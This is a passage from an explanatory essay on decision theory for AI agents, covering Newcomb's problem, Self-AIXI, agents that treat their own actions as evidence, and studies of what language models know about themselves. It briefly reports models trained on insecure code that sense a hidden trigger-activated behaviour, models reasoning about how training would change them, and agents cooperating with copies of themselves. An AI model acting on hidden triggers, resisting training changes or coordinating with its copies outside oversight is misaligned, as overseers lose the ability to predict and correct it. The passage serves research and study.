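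Oesterheld considers single decisions by an agent that already understands its situation, and leaves out how it learned. But the point about scores also applies to training. If REINFORCE uses the evidential overseer's scores, it makes taking one box more likely, since that scores 900,000 while taking both scores 101,000. The trained agent then takes one box without having any decision theory of its own.

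### Agents that predict their own actions

A self-model can also replace some of an agent's planning. The theoretical agent AIXI would need an impossible amount of computation to search all its possible future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya et al., 2023) defines a variant called Self-AIXI that looks only one step ahead. It keeps one set of probabilities for the environments it might be in, and another for the policies it might be running. For each possible action, it estimates the return from taking that action now and afterwards behaving as its self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate, then revises both sets of probabilities by Bayes' rule.

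The courier can do the same at her airfield. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that she is someone who drives on in a storm with probability 0.9 and someone who does so with probability 0.1. Under her self-model, the probability that she drives on is therefore 0.5. Going to the airfield is then worth 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.61, slightly more than the direct road. She goes, a storm comes, and she compares 0.5 with 0.2 and drives on. By Bayes' rule she is now 90 per cent sure that she is the first kind of person, so she predicts that she will drive on in the next storm with probability 0.82. The airfield is now worth about 0.67. As she sees herself drive on in more storms, its value approaches 0.68. It would reach the full plan's 0.7 only if her self-model also included someone who always drives on in a storm.

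Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected return approaches AIXI's, under several assumptions. Self-AIXI must include the real environment among the environments it considers, and its own policy among the policies it considers. They also assume that errors in its estimates don't grow too much when it considers actions it would not normally take, which they conjecture holds except in unusual cases. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) adds that the agent has to explore enough to learn about its environment. In small experiments with practical approximations of the two agents, self-prediction did better than pure planning in three environments and equally well in two.

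The assumption about the agent's own policy is hard to satisfy because that policy depends on what the agent considers possible. Adding the policy to the list of possibilities changes the agent's beliefs and may change its policy, in which case the new policy has to be added too. When several agents predict one another, each addition can change every agent's policy. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They make it possible to define a class of policies that contains the ideal agents reasoning about that class. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), these oracles also solve the problem for Self-AIXI.

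Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues combine the two in an agent that assigns probabilities to whole *universes*, each containing an environment and the agent's own policy. The agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about the rest of the world. For instance, if other agents come from the same base model or have found the same solution to a common problem, its own actions help it predict theirs.

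They illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and an exact copy of it. Mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other 0. An agent whose beliefs about itself and the world are separate defects, since defecting earns 1 more whatever the other player does. An agent that knows it is playing a copy expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

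An agent can cooperate even if it is unsure that its opponent is a copy. Suppose it thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise toss a fair coin. Cooperating is worth 2s + (1 − s) × 1 = 1 + s, and defecting is worth s + (1 − s) × 2 = 2 − s, so the agent cooperates if s is above one half. Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity more generally, by how much information the agent's policy carries about its environment. If the policy carries none, the agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs.

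They also prove that if the agent assigns the real universe a positive probability, its predictions become accurate, including those about its own actions. They choose the evidential approach partly because it resembles the way current language models predict the next piece of a sequence, whether that piece records an action or an observation. The results concern ideal agents with unlimited computing power.

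### What language models know about themselves

A language model's training data includes a great deal of text about language models, so it may describe itself correctly without any access to its own policy. Binder, Chua and colleagues tested for such access in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained a model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as whether it would choose a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a different model on the first one's actual behaviour and had it make the same predictions. The first model usually predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, which suggests that it used information that was not in the record of its behaviour. In one comparison, the first model was right a little under half the time and the other about a third of the time. The advantage lasted after further training changed the first model's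 behaviour, but the researchers could not reproduce it on more complex tasks.

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in certain ways without describing the behaviour to them. One model learned from examples of risky economic choices and another from examples of insecure computer code. When asked, the first described itself as risk-seeking and the second said that its code was insecure. Some models could also tell that they had a behaviour that only a particular trigger would set off, but by default they could not state the trigger. So training a model to have a tendency can also teach it to describe that tendency. The model might have learned both together, without using one to produce the other.

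*A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems* (Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contains some questions with answers that every decision theorist accepts and others on which theorists disagree. Models that did better on the first kind tended to favour evidential decision theory on the second. Their views were also fairly consistent across different kinds of question. The models of that time were much weaker than current ones, and a model's answers about a hypothetical predictor may not match its behaviour when something actually reads its policy. Researchers have also found language models reasoning about how training would change them.

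### When an agent chooses its policy

An agent with a correct self-model does not necessarily choose between policies. The courier at the airfield predicts her own behaviour, but she uses the prediction to compare acts. To choose a policy, an agent has to predict the results of several policies it could follow, including how anyone who reads the policy would respond, then compare them and follow the best one.

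A repeated version of Newcomb's problem shows how much these can differ. Suppose an evidential agent does not know p, its own probability of taking one box. It initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, and it believes that its acts and the predictor's guesses are all independent draws with probability p. In the first round, taking one box is evidence that p is high. The agent expects the opaque box to be full with probability 2/3 if it takes one box and 1/3 if it takes both, so it takes one.

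After each round the agent has seen two more draws, its own act and the contents of the box. The better it knows p, the less it learns from one more act. After n rounds, taking one box raises its estimate of the chance of a million by only 1/(2n + 3). After 498 rounds this increase is worth about $1,001, slightly more than the $1,000 in the transparent box. After 499 rounds it is worth about $999, so the agent takes both boxes. It still expects to find the million, since the box has been full every time. But the predictor has read the policy the agent runs, so the box is empty from then on. Learning about itself has reduced the agent's winnings from $1,000,000 to $1,000 a round.

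An agent that ranks policies ranks p = 1 highest, however many rounds it has seen. The evidential agent goes wrong partly because its self-model allows only for a fixed p, and not for a rule that changes its behaviour after 499 rounds. A richer self-model could anticipate the switch, but the agent would still have to treat the rule as something it can choose, and not only as a fact about itself to discover.

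*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would have the best results. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor computes the same function, the output determines both the prediction and the act, so the agent takes one box. Meulemans and colleagues left this theory out of their framework, along with a version of evidential decision theory that conditions on the whole policy. They found both hard to formalise for sequences of decisions.

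Kenton and colleagues' method of changing what actions do could help identify an agent that chooses policies for their results. Suppose an agent takes one box, and an experimenter then tells it that the predictor now reads a stranger's policy instead. The agent should switch to taking both boxes if it chose its policy for the results, but not if it takes one box out of habit. An evidential agent would also switch, so the experimenter needs another test. She could let the agent look inside the opaque box before it chooses, and have the predictor put the million there only if the agent's policy is to leave the $1,000 behind when it sees the million. Once an evidential agent has seen the million, its act is no longer evidence about what the box contains, so it takes both boxes. An agent that follows the best policy takes only the opaque box, much as an updateless agent pays in the counterfactual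 mugging.

For a language model, the answer depends partly on how much its reasoning controls. Its weights stay fixed while people use it, so it cannot rewrite its whole policy during a conversation. But if it adopts a rule for a long task and follows it, it has chosen a policy for that task. The same model may also meet the same question in thousands of separate conversations. If its reasoning reliably leads to the same conclusion in all of them, it decides for all of them, whether or not it knows this.

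Even when an agent really does choose its policy, further training can undo the choice. If the agent decides to take one box and almost never tries both, REINFORCE has very few two-box trials to compare with the others and leaves p close to 1. But if the engineer forces the agent to explore, the occasional two-box trials earn 1,000 more on average, and the updates slowly reverse its choice.
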